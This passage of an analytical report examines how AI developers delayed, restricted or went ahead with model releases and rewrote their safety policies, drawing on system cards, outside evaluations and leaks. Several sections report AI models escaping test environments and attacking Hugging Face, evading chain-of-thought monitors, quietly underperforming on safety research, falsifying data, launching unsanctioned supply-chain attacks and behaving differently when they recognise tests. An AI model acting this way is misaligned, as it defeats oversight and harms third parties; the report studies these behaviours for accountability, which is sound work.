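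In June Anthropic released a version with more safeguards. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch. Amodei has said the whole wait was four months. The June release gives some support to the safety explanation, because access widened when the safeguards improved. But access could also have widened because a shortage of computing power had eased by then. The government's export control order disrupted access again soon afterwards.

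Restricting a model does not always keep unauthorized users out. The blog post on Astra reports that a group on Discord, a chat service, guessed the web address of Anthropic's restricted model using the company's naming habits and a contractor's access. An access limit can therefore be a real change to a release decision but protect the public less than the developer intended.

### The open-weight model of 2025

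OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice, for different reasons. In March 2025 the company announced that it would publish the weights of a new language model within months. In June, Sam Altman postponed the release until later in the summer, saying that the research team had made an unexpected advance that was worth the wait. In July, days before the new launch date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He said that OpenAI could not take the weights back after publishing them.

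OpenAI released the models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks after the second planned date. Before the release, its staff trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to imitate what an attacker might do with the weights. Even this version did not reach the High threshold, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

In July, Altman postponed the release to run tests, not because of a bad result. If his explanation is true, self-assessment still affected the launch date, because OpenAI waited for the results. But the model was never flagged, so the case does not show what OpenAI would have done if the model had failed.

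Competition may also explain the delay. On the day of the second postponement, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, and OpenAI might have wanted more time to improve its own. The special tests that OpenAI later described fit its stated reason better, but it could have run safety tests and improved the model in the same three weeks.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

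Outside OpenAI and Anthropic, clear cases are much harder to find. In August 2025, Google gave subscribers access to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on difficult problems. Google reported in the model card that the model had reached an early-warning level for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and treated this as a reason to add safeguards. It did not publish an earlier plan for the launch, so outsiders cannot tell which safeguards it would have used anyway.

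Meta's clearest case dates from July 2023, when it released three sizes of its Llama 2 model and held back a fourth, with 34 billion parameters. Meta wrote in its paper that staff had not had enough time to test that model by trying to make it misbehave. As with OpenAI's open-weight model, the stated reason was unfinished testing rather than bad results. Meta called this a delay, but the general-purpose 34-billion-parameter model never came out. Meta made the decision a few days before it signed the White House commitments, so it was not carrying out that pledge. It also lost little by holding the model back, because a larger and more capable Llama 2 model was already available.

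Meta and Anthropic have since reported models escaping from sandboxes during internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These escapes count as evidence here only if a company changed its release plans because of them.

xAI's best-known restriction came after launch and under heavy outside pressure. In January 2026 the company limited the image tools of its chatbot, Grok, after users had made sexualised pictures of real people and governments in several countries had threatened to act. Its own tests might have revealed the problem before launch.

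The Chinese developer DeepSeek postponed its R2 model in 2025. The Financial Times attributed the delay to trouble with training on Huawei's chips. Even safety-related delays would be hard to interpret in China, because the law requires security assessments and official registration for many public chatbots. A developer that held back a chatbot might be acting on its own test results or waiting for the authorities.

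OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, so this limited release is also not an example of voluntary restraint.

### The cases compared

The last column of the table rates the evidence that an internal test, or the need to finish one, caused the change, not how much safer the change made the model.

| Developer and model | Type of change | Length | Strength of evidence |
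|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Added safeguards | No planned end | Strong: the rule came first, and a sister model without the flag kept the weaker rules |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra cybersecurity abilities (2026) | Restricted access and added safeguards | From launch, with wider access planned | Fairly strong: the limits matched the result, though some would have come anyway |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Cancelled | A successor came out 17 to 47 days after the planned date | Fairly strong: OpenAI had planned an October launch, but several incidents came just before the decision |
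| OpenAI, open-weight model (2025) | Delayed | About three weeks | Moderate: the company waited for tests, but a rival launched the same day |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos (2026) | Restricted access | Four months, by Amodei's account | Moderate: safety, computing power and publicity could all have contributed |
| Meta, Llama 2 34B (2023) | Delayed, then never released | Permanent | Moderate: Meta gave the reason at the time, but little else is known |
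| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra launch (2026) | Delayed | Unknown | Weak to moderate: there was no public launch date, and the Hugging Face incident came first |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025) | Added safeguards | No known end | Weak: the safeguards that Google had already planned are unknown |

Most of these changes are delays, access limits or added safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only announced cancellation, and OpenAI was selling a replacement within two months. The table omits any cancellation that a company did not announce.

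The four cases from 2023 and 2025 are the clearest evidence on testing without penalties, because they came before SB 53 took effect. Developers added safeguards in two cases, delayed a release by about three weeks in another, and in the fourth did not release a model whose larger version was already available. None of these decisions clearly caused a developer to lose a lead over its competitors.

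OpenAI and Anthropic made the more expensive changes in 2026, when SB 53 was in force and AI incidents were drawing much more attention. The models had also become much more dangerous by then, which gave their developers more reason to hold them back, so the law and the publicity do not explain the whole difference.

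## Releases that went ahead and rules that were rewritten

Developers have also gone ahead with releases after a warning or a poor result. These cases are harder to find than delays because companies have little reason to publicise them. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked emails and the companies' own safety reports. A developer can also avoid holding a model back by changing the rule that would have required it to do so. In those cases, outsiders can often compare the old and new wording.

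### Staff warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed the company's top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge their abilities or to keep them secure. The New York Times saw the emails and reported on them on 29 September 2026, in an article republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the executives' answer that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI took no extra security measures.

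Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Outside researchers found flaws that exposed staff messages, internal code and users' chats, and said OpenAI at first dismissed their reports. Employees said the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

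OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. But in its technical account of the break-in, published in August, it had already acknowledged missing or failing to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The emails are fairly strong evidence because they predate the incident, so hindsight could not have influenced them. They show that executives put a release date ahead of a request for better monitoring. It is less clear that agreeing to the request would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI did not intend to release the research models that escaped, so the executives may have been hurrying tests of other models. But OpenAI's later, improved monitoring would have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face, so the employees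 were probably asking for something useful.

No model had failed a test when the employees wrote, so the release schedule affected the quality of the testing rather than the response to a result. Counts of flagged models don't measure this pressure, since a company that tests hastily may flag fewer models.

Marcus predicts that the story will be "Exhibit One" if anyone sues OpenAI over the attacks. The reputation view relies partly on this fear of lawsuits, but the executives already faced that risk when they answered the emails, and they still did not slow the tests.

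### The fall in Astra's monitorability

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even though it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a decline that OpenAI disclosed at launch. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitorability is how well developers can detect misbehaviour by scanning this text. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary text.

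OpenAI responded that Astra was less likely to misbehave in the first place. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to more of the model's use, and acknowledged that it needed ways of checking alignment that do not depend on written reasoning.

The drop in flags may partly reflect the drop in monitorability. As an invented example, suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and monitors flag 80 of them, while Astra misbehaves in 80 tasks and monitors flag 40. Flags would fall by half, but misbehaviour would fall by only a fifth. The problem would be smaller if the monitors relied mainly on what the models did rather than on what they wrote.

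OpenAI's overview gave no minimum level of monitorability for a release, so Astra was not flagged on this measure. Later that month OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over poor alignment results, again without publishing a threshold. Outsiders therefore have little basis for predicting which declines the company will accept.

### Anthropic's case against slowing down

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report that raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered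 improvements in ability. It had no plans to release Model 2, but this is not evidence of restraint, because the company told Axios that it routinely trains experimental models it does not intend to sell.

Anthropic did not slow development broadly, and argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

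That argument depends on the safeguards working as described, and the same Risk Report gave a reason to doubt that they did. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats by contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These filters were among the main ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. Contractors are easier to vet than the public, and Anthropic's policy allowed different safeguards for trusted users, so the gap may not have broken a rule, even though it lasted eleven months.

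In its previous report, from February, Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the outside evaluator METR, had already found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This finding does not mean that METR thought the risk was high.

On 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work. In July it had reported that its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, including one run by the UK AI Security Institute. It then stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In *Improving our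 alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admitted that its test environments had largely relied on "a single layer of defense" when they needed several.

So Anthropic had probably already suspended part of its training when it argued that a pause was unnecessary. The two positions are compatible if it was arguing only against a general pause, but the July incidents still gave the company less reason to be confident in its safeguards. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, training slowed after models had misbehaved outside a test environment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both pauses but told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Safety frameworks could provide some of that predictability if companies kept their rules even when they became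 expensive to follow.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic wrote in its first scaling policy, in 2023, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic has since changed this and several other commitments.

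| Subject | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening rules because of a competitor | Only in an "extreme emergency" (2023) | Allowed if a competitor passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards (October 2024) |
| Planning for the next safety level | Define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 (2023) | Reconsider all the thresholds whenever safeguards are upgraded (March 2025) |
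| Theft of model weights by insiders | ASL-3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state (May 2025) |
| Automated AI research | Make a case that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, at which such a case is a recommendation to the whole industry (February 2026) |
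| Halting | No training or release of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Delay required only under certain conditions, which depend on competitors (February 2026) |

The change of March 2025 led to a dispute when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May. It was the company's first model with ASL-3 protections, and critics pointed out that Anthropic had promised to fully define ASL-4 by then but had not done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that the current one contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered tests to give early warning of ASL-4 abilities, which the current policy did not describe in detail.

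The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, but only in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
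- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match their precautions.

Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is about to build a comparable model. The policy would not require Anthropic to pause in that case, though a revision in April 2026 made explicit that it may still choose to. In the two-developer game, this policy is equivalent to holding back only while the other developer does.

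GovAI notes that the old commitments were already conditional in principle, because they included a clause about competitors. But under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not remove any safeguards already in place.

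### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The version of April 2025 instead asks whether the safeguards for a High-capability model sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It also contains a clause for the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, provided that it:

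- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

These conditions make the clause narrower than a general right to follow competitors. Because OpenAI must announce any change, outsiders would also know when it had used the clause. But OpenAI itself judges the effect on overall risk, and being safer than a reckless competitor is not a demanding standard. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its overview of Astra's safety. The Midas Project separately accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

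### Scores for twelve frameworks

Other companies besides Anthropic and OpenAI also had loose rules. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted partly from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on every criterion.

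Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers, and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
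| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Deciding who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy committees and audits from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still new. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

The study is better evidence of whether companies' rules could constrain a release than of what companies did. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can continue without breaking that promise or rewriting its rules. The researchers also warned that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure their risk against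 competitors'. The scores are based on written policies and on the researchers' judgement, and low marks against the standards of nuclear power do not show that any company released a dangerous model.

The study found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. This fits Zhu's later finding that most of the important changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The study gave its highest score to Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced two months later.

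### Were the early rules badly drawn?

The main defence of the rewrite is that Anthropic corrected mistakes. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He had worked with METR on the original idea, which was to push companies to build safeguards quickly and give lawmakers practices to copy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he now considers mistaken.

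Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without the old policy or something very similar. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. This supports the earlier evidence from Claude Opus 4 that a written rule can change a product when the company is able to comply.

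Karnofsky thinks the higher safety levels had the opposite effect. People at Anthropic generally took them to mean that the company would have to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers, possibly within two years. He saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He concludes that rules work best when their targets are ambitious but achievable.

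Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement of the rewrite that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models arrive before such studies finish.

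The ambiguity is a good reason to revise thresholds but a weaker reason to drop a requirement to halt, because Anthropic had already handled uncertainty about Opus 4 by applying the stronger safeguards.

The argument that some safeguards were impossible also explains only part of the change. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that called the highest of RAND's security levels "currently not possible". But the rewrite also turned the level below that into a recommendation for the industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic was to stop and wait if safeguards were not ready in time, so it may have been able to comply by pausing, though that would have been expensive.

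Anthropic's remaining argument is about competitors. It believes that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but it is also the reason the competition view predicts a developer would give for abandoning a burdensome rule. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitment before it had to decide whether to pause over any model.

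GovAI's researchers first reacted negatively to the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. Karnofsky similarly doubted that any frontier company would slow down "by a significant amount" because of such a policy. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra that August is some evidence against this, although the company still released the model within a month.

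Several readers of Karnofsky's post called the change a broken promise. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards but not to remove the conditional halt, and wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes and had seen few specifics about who had promised what. If employees gave such assurances, Anthropic gained recruits and goodwill from a commitment that it could withdraw when keeping it became burdensome.

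### Telling learning from retreat

A company can have good reasons to revise its rules. Language models were mostly chatbots in 2023, and a company that never changed its rules from that year would now be applying them to agents that can operate computers. To judge whether a company learned something or backed away from its commitments, outsiders can look at what it was about to release, what reasons it gave and whether it recorded the change publicly.

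| Revision | What was happening at the time | Stated reason | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: time between full evaluations extended from three months to six | It had finished its latest evaluations three days late | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | Change log; Anthropic also disclosed the missed deadline |
| Anthropic, March 2025: promise to define the next level dropped | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 | The promise would add unnecessary complexity | Policy's change log, but not the summary on the website |
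| OpenAI, April 2025: clause on competitors added | One day before the o3 and o4-mini models, which stayed below the High threshold | A competitor's release could raise the existing level of risk | Published in the new framework |
| Anthropic, May 2025: more insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Misuse was likelier to come from users who got around the safeguards than from stolen weights | Change log and website |
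| Anthropic, February 2026: halt dropped | Two weeks after it reported growing difficulty in ruling out a threshold for automated research | Ambiguous thresholds, slow government action and competitors | Prominent announcement |

The timing of a revision can mislead, because Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026 and some revisions were likely to fall shortly before a launch. Whether the next model would have broken the old rule is stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4 would have broken the promise to define ASL-4, which makes the March 2025 change look more like a retreat. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic could have met the insider security standard that it changed in May 2025.

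On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's job, a threshold that would have obliged it to make a formal case for their safety. Two weeks later it rewrote its rules and replaced that threshold with a higher one. It had judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old threshold, and had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model. Anthropic therefore did not need the rewrite to release the model, but the rewrite removed an obligation that it might soon have had to meet.

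A stated reason is more useful when experts can check it. They can test whether stolen weights are a likelier route to a weapon than a user who gets around the filters, but it is much harder to test the claim that a promise adds complexity. The reason should also explain the whole change. Ambiguous thresholds, for example, do not explain why the halt was dropped.

A change log helps only if it includes what the company removed. Anthropic (2026) keeps a history of its policy online, where the entry for March 2025 mentions a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds. Only the change log inside the policy itself shows that Anthropic also dropped a commitment.

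OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 while Astra's release was pending, which is poor timing by this standard. The company explained that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But OpenAI judged Astra by the old thresholds, so it did not use the rewrite to avoid flagging that model.

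## What outsiders can see of the tests and decisions

Outsiders can compare two versions of a published rule, but they rarely see the test results and meetings behind a release decision. They have to piece together what happened from system cards, outside evaluations, scorecards, incident reports and leaks, all of which are incomplete.

### System cards

A system card gives the most detail about a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) emphasised in its overview that flags for serious misbehaviour had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. Further down, it reported that flags for searching for login credentials had become more common. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had used exposed credentials, so a reader worried about a repeat of that incident would want to know both results.

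The developer decides what goes into a card and can revise it. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a warning to its card that seeing no failures in the alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart comparing models to reduce confusion, and later corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. OpenAI listed these edits in a change log, but anyone who decided to use Astra in its first few days had only the earlier version to rely on.

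A card also covers only what the developer knows at the time of writing. OpenAI reported at launch that UK AISI had found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research. Two months later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that Astra had quietly underperformed on some safety research and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. UK AISI had used different tasks, so both findings may be correct, but the card contained only the more reassuring one.

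### Late and missing cards

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, on 16 April. The Future of Life Institute, which compared seven developers' safety reports that July, noted that Google planned to publish a detailed technical report only after making the 2.5 series generally available. Google called the March release a preview, so under this plan the full report was not yet due, even though people were already using the model.

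xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, and published a model card six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. But until the card came out, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had found nothing or had found a problem and launched anyway.

By November 2025, Google and xAI were both publishing model cards at launch. Google released one for Gemini 3 Pro, with a separate report on its safety framework, and xAI released one for Grok 4.1. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report at launch.

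Reports also vary in length and content. In the institute's comparison, Anthropic's card for two Claude 4 models was 122 pages long, and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17. DeepSeek's 22-page report on its R1 model included nothing on safety tests.

### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model with its safeguards, without them, or both ways. Results with safeguards indicate what a user of the finished product can get from it, while results without them indicate how much harm the model could do if someone stole it or got around its protections.

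*Mind the Mitigation Gap* includes a small demonstration of why it is necessary to test both what a model knows and what it refuses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each correctly answered 70–75% of a set of questions about dangerous chemistry. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge scores alone would make the two models look equally dangerous, while the refusals alone would hide how much o1 could tell someone who got around its safeguards. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they instead measured knowledge with questions mild enough to avoid refusals.

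Results with and without a safeguard also show how much it reduces harm. OpenAI tested whether its models caused unintended harm, such as unauthorised purchases, while using workplace software. It ran the tests with and without instructions on when to ask the user for approval. The instructions cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The final figures alone would not have shown that Sol's safety depended much more heavily on the instructions than Astra's did.

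### Outside evaluation

An outside evaluator can publish a result that differs from the developer's. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing firm Irregular reported that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical partly because its experts had seen the model break into a well-protected browser and operating system. The two teams may have tested different targets or meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI's conclusion was the more alarming of the two, so companies do not always play down what their models can do.

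*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The researchers could map only the funding and evaluators that the organisations disclosed.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often have limited access, information and time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about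 Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and the model often mentioned that it was in a test.

Testing a finished model also reveals little about how the company uses it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge the safeguards there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to non-public information so they can verify companies' claims.

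### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and UK AISI both tested whether Astra would attack computer systems outside its assigned task. Each compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they got opposite results.

For its test, OpenAI planted tempting targets, or "honeypots", around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Each honeypot, such as an internal server for software packages, held a second copy of the answer that a model could steal. OpenAI reported that Sol attacked the honeypots in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned task legitimately 1.3% of the time.

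UK AISI used a tool in which other AI models simulate the computers, websites and people that the tested model deals with. Its researchers had a model write 100 hacking exercises, each with a list of permitted targets, and ran each exercise five times. In most, the tested model began with a summary of its earlier failed attempts, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.

In the most serious runs, Astra looked for open-source software that the target used, created a fake identity and tried to slip malicious code into that software. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches the victim through a supplier. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra reached the final step, trying to deliver the code, in 29% of runs. Sol did so in 6%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did in a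 smaller set of tests.

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | UK AISI's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The hardest ExploitGym tasks | Hacking exercises, usually after many failed attempts |
| Forbidden shortcut | Attacking planted servers near the task | Attacking open-source projects on a simulated internet |
| Safeguards that block cyberattacks | Off | Off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol took the shortcut | 56% | 6% |
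| GPT-6 Astra took the shortcut | 0% | 29% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If Astra had a 29% probability of attacking in each honeypot test, the probability of no attacks in just 20 tests would be 0.71²⁰, or about 0.1%. The safeguards cannot explain the difference either, because neither team had them on.

The tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave, and it may have learned to leave nearby servers alone without learning that a list of permitted targets excludes everything else. UK AISI's researchers took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often and added a sentence saying that anything not on the list was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the same scenarios without that sentence, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. The reply was always an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and Astra treated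 this as approval in 44% of runs.

Astra also suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. The 29% would overstate the danger in real use if Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, but it also attacked a target that it had described as probably real. In another case, it miscounted a file's 64-character fingerprint as 63 characters and concluded that the fingerprint was fake.

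OpenAI knew about this behaviour when it launched Astra. The system card included results from an earlier, less realistic version of UK AISI's test, in which Astra took such actions in 60 of 499 runs. OpenAI released the model with safeguards designed to block cyberattacks, which may have been a reasonable response. But it had other reasons to add those safeguards, and outsiders cannot tell whether the institute's result changed anything about the launch.

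### Models that recognise a test

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and they are recognising tests more often. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months.

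A model might behave better when it detects signs that it is being graded. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher who posts as peralice (2026) added one line to a test, telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed. The researcher calls the result very tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

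A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and false descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

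A test score can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The obvious way to check a score is to compare it with how the model behaves in real use, but the developer usually holds the records of that use.

### Whether companies respond to outside findings

Even an accurate test affects a release only if the developer acts on it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had done so. Its researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings and then narrowed them down:

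- 211 were adverse results from tests of an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.
- 179 of those also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- 25 of the 179, or 14%, had a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public. The other 154, or 86%, did not.

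To count as a response, a company's action had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, rather than a general promise to improve safety. The company also had to say publicly that it had acted because of the finding. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent qualifies because the company described the fix and credited CAISI with finding the flaws.

The researchers also looked for effects on policy. They documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

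The 86% figure may overstate how often companies ignored serious warnings, because a company might fix a flaw without announcing it or decide that its existing safeguards already dealt with the problem. If companies had quietly fixed 60 of the 154, they would have responded to 85 of 179 findings, or 47%. Companies also had little time to respond to findings published shortly before the study ended.

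The sample contains only published reports, so it misses any tests that evaluators ran before launch and kept confidential. Those tests may have more influence, because the company can still change the model easily. The study would also count a documented response that did not involve a release decision, such as adding a filter to a model that the company had been selling for months.

The study therefore measures how often the public can confirm that a company acted on a serious finding. 14% is a poor result on that narrower question, particularly since a company that fixes a problem often benefits from announcing it.

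### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the latest edition, in July 2026, and that Anthropic led in five of six areas. The companies did badly on preparation for "existential" threats, according to *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (Digital Journal, 2026).

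Anthropic ranked first among the nine companies five months after it dropped its commitment to halt. It may still have had the best practices of the nine, but a high rank does not show that a company's rules are getting stricter or would stop a dangerous release. As with the scores for the White House commitments, a company can also raise its grade by publishing more, without changing any release.

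### Incident reports and leaks

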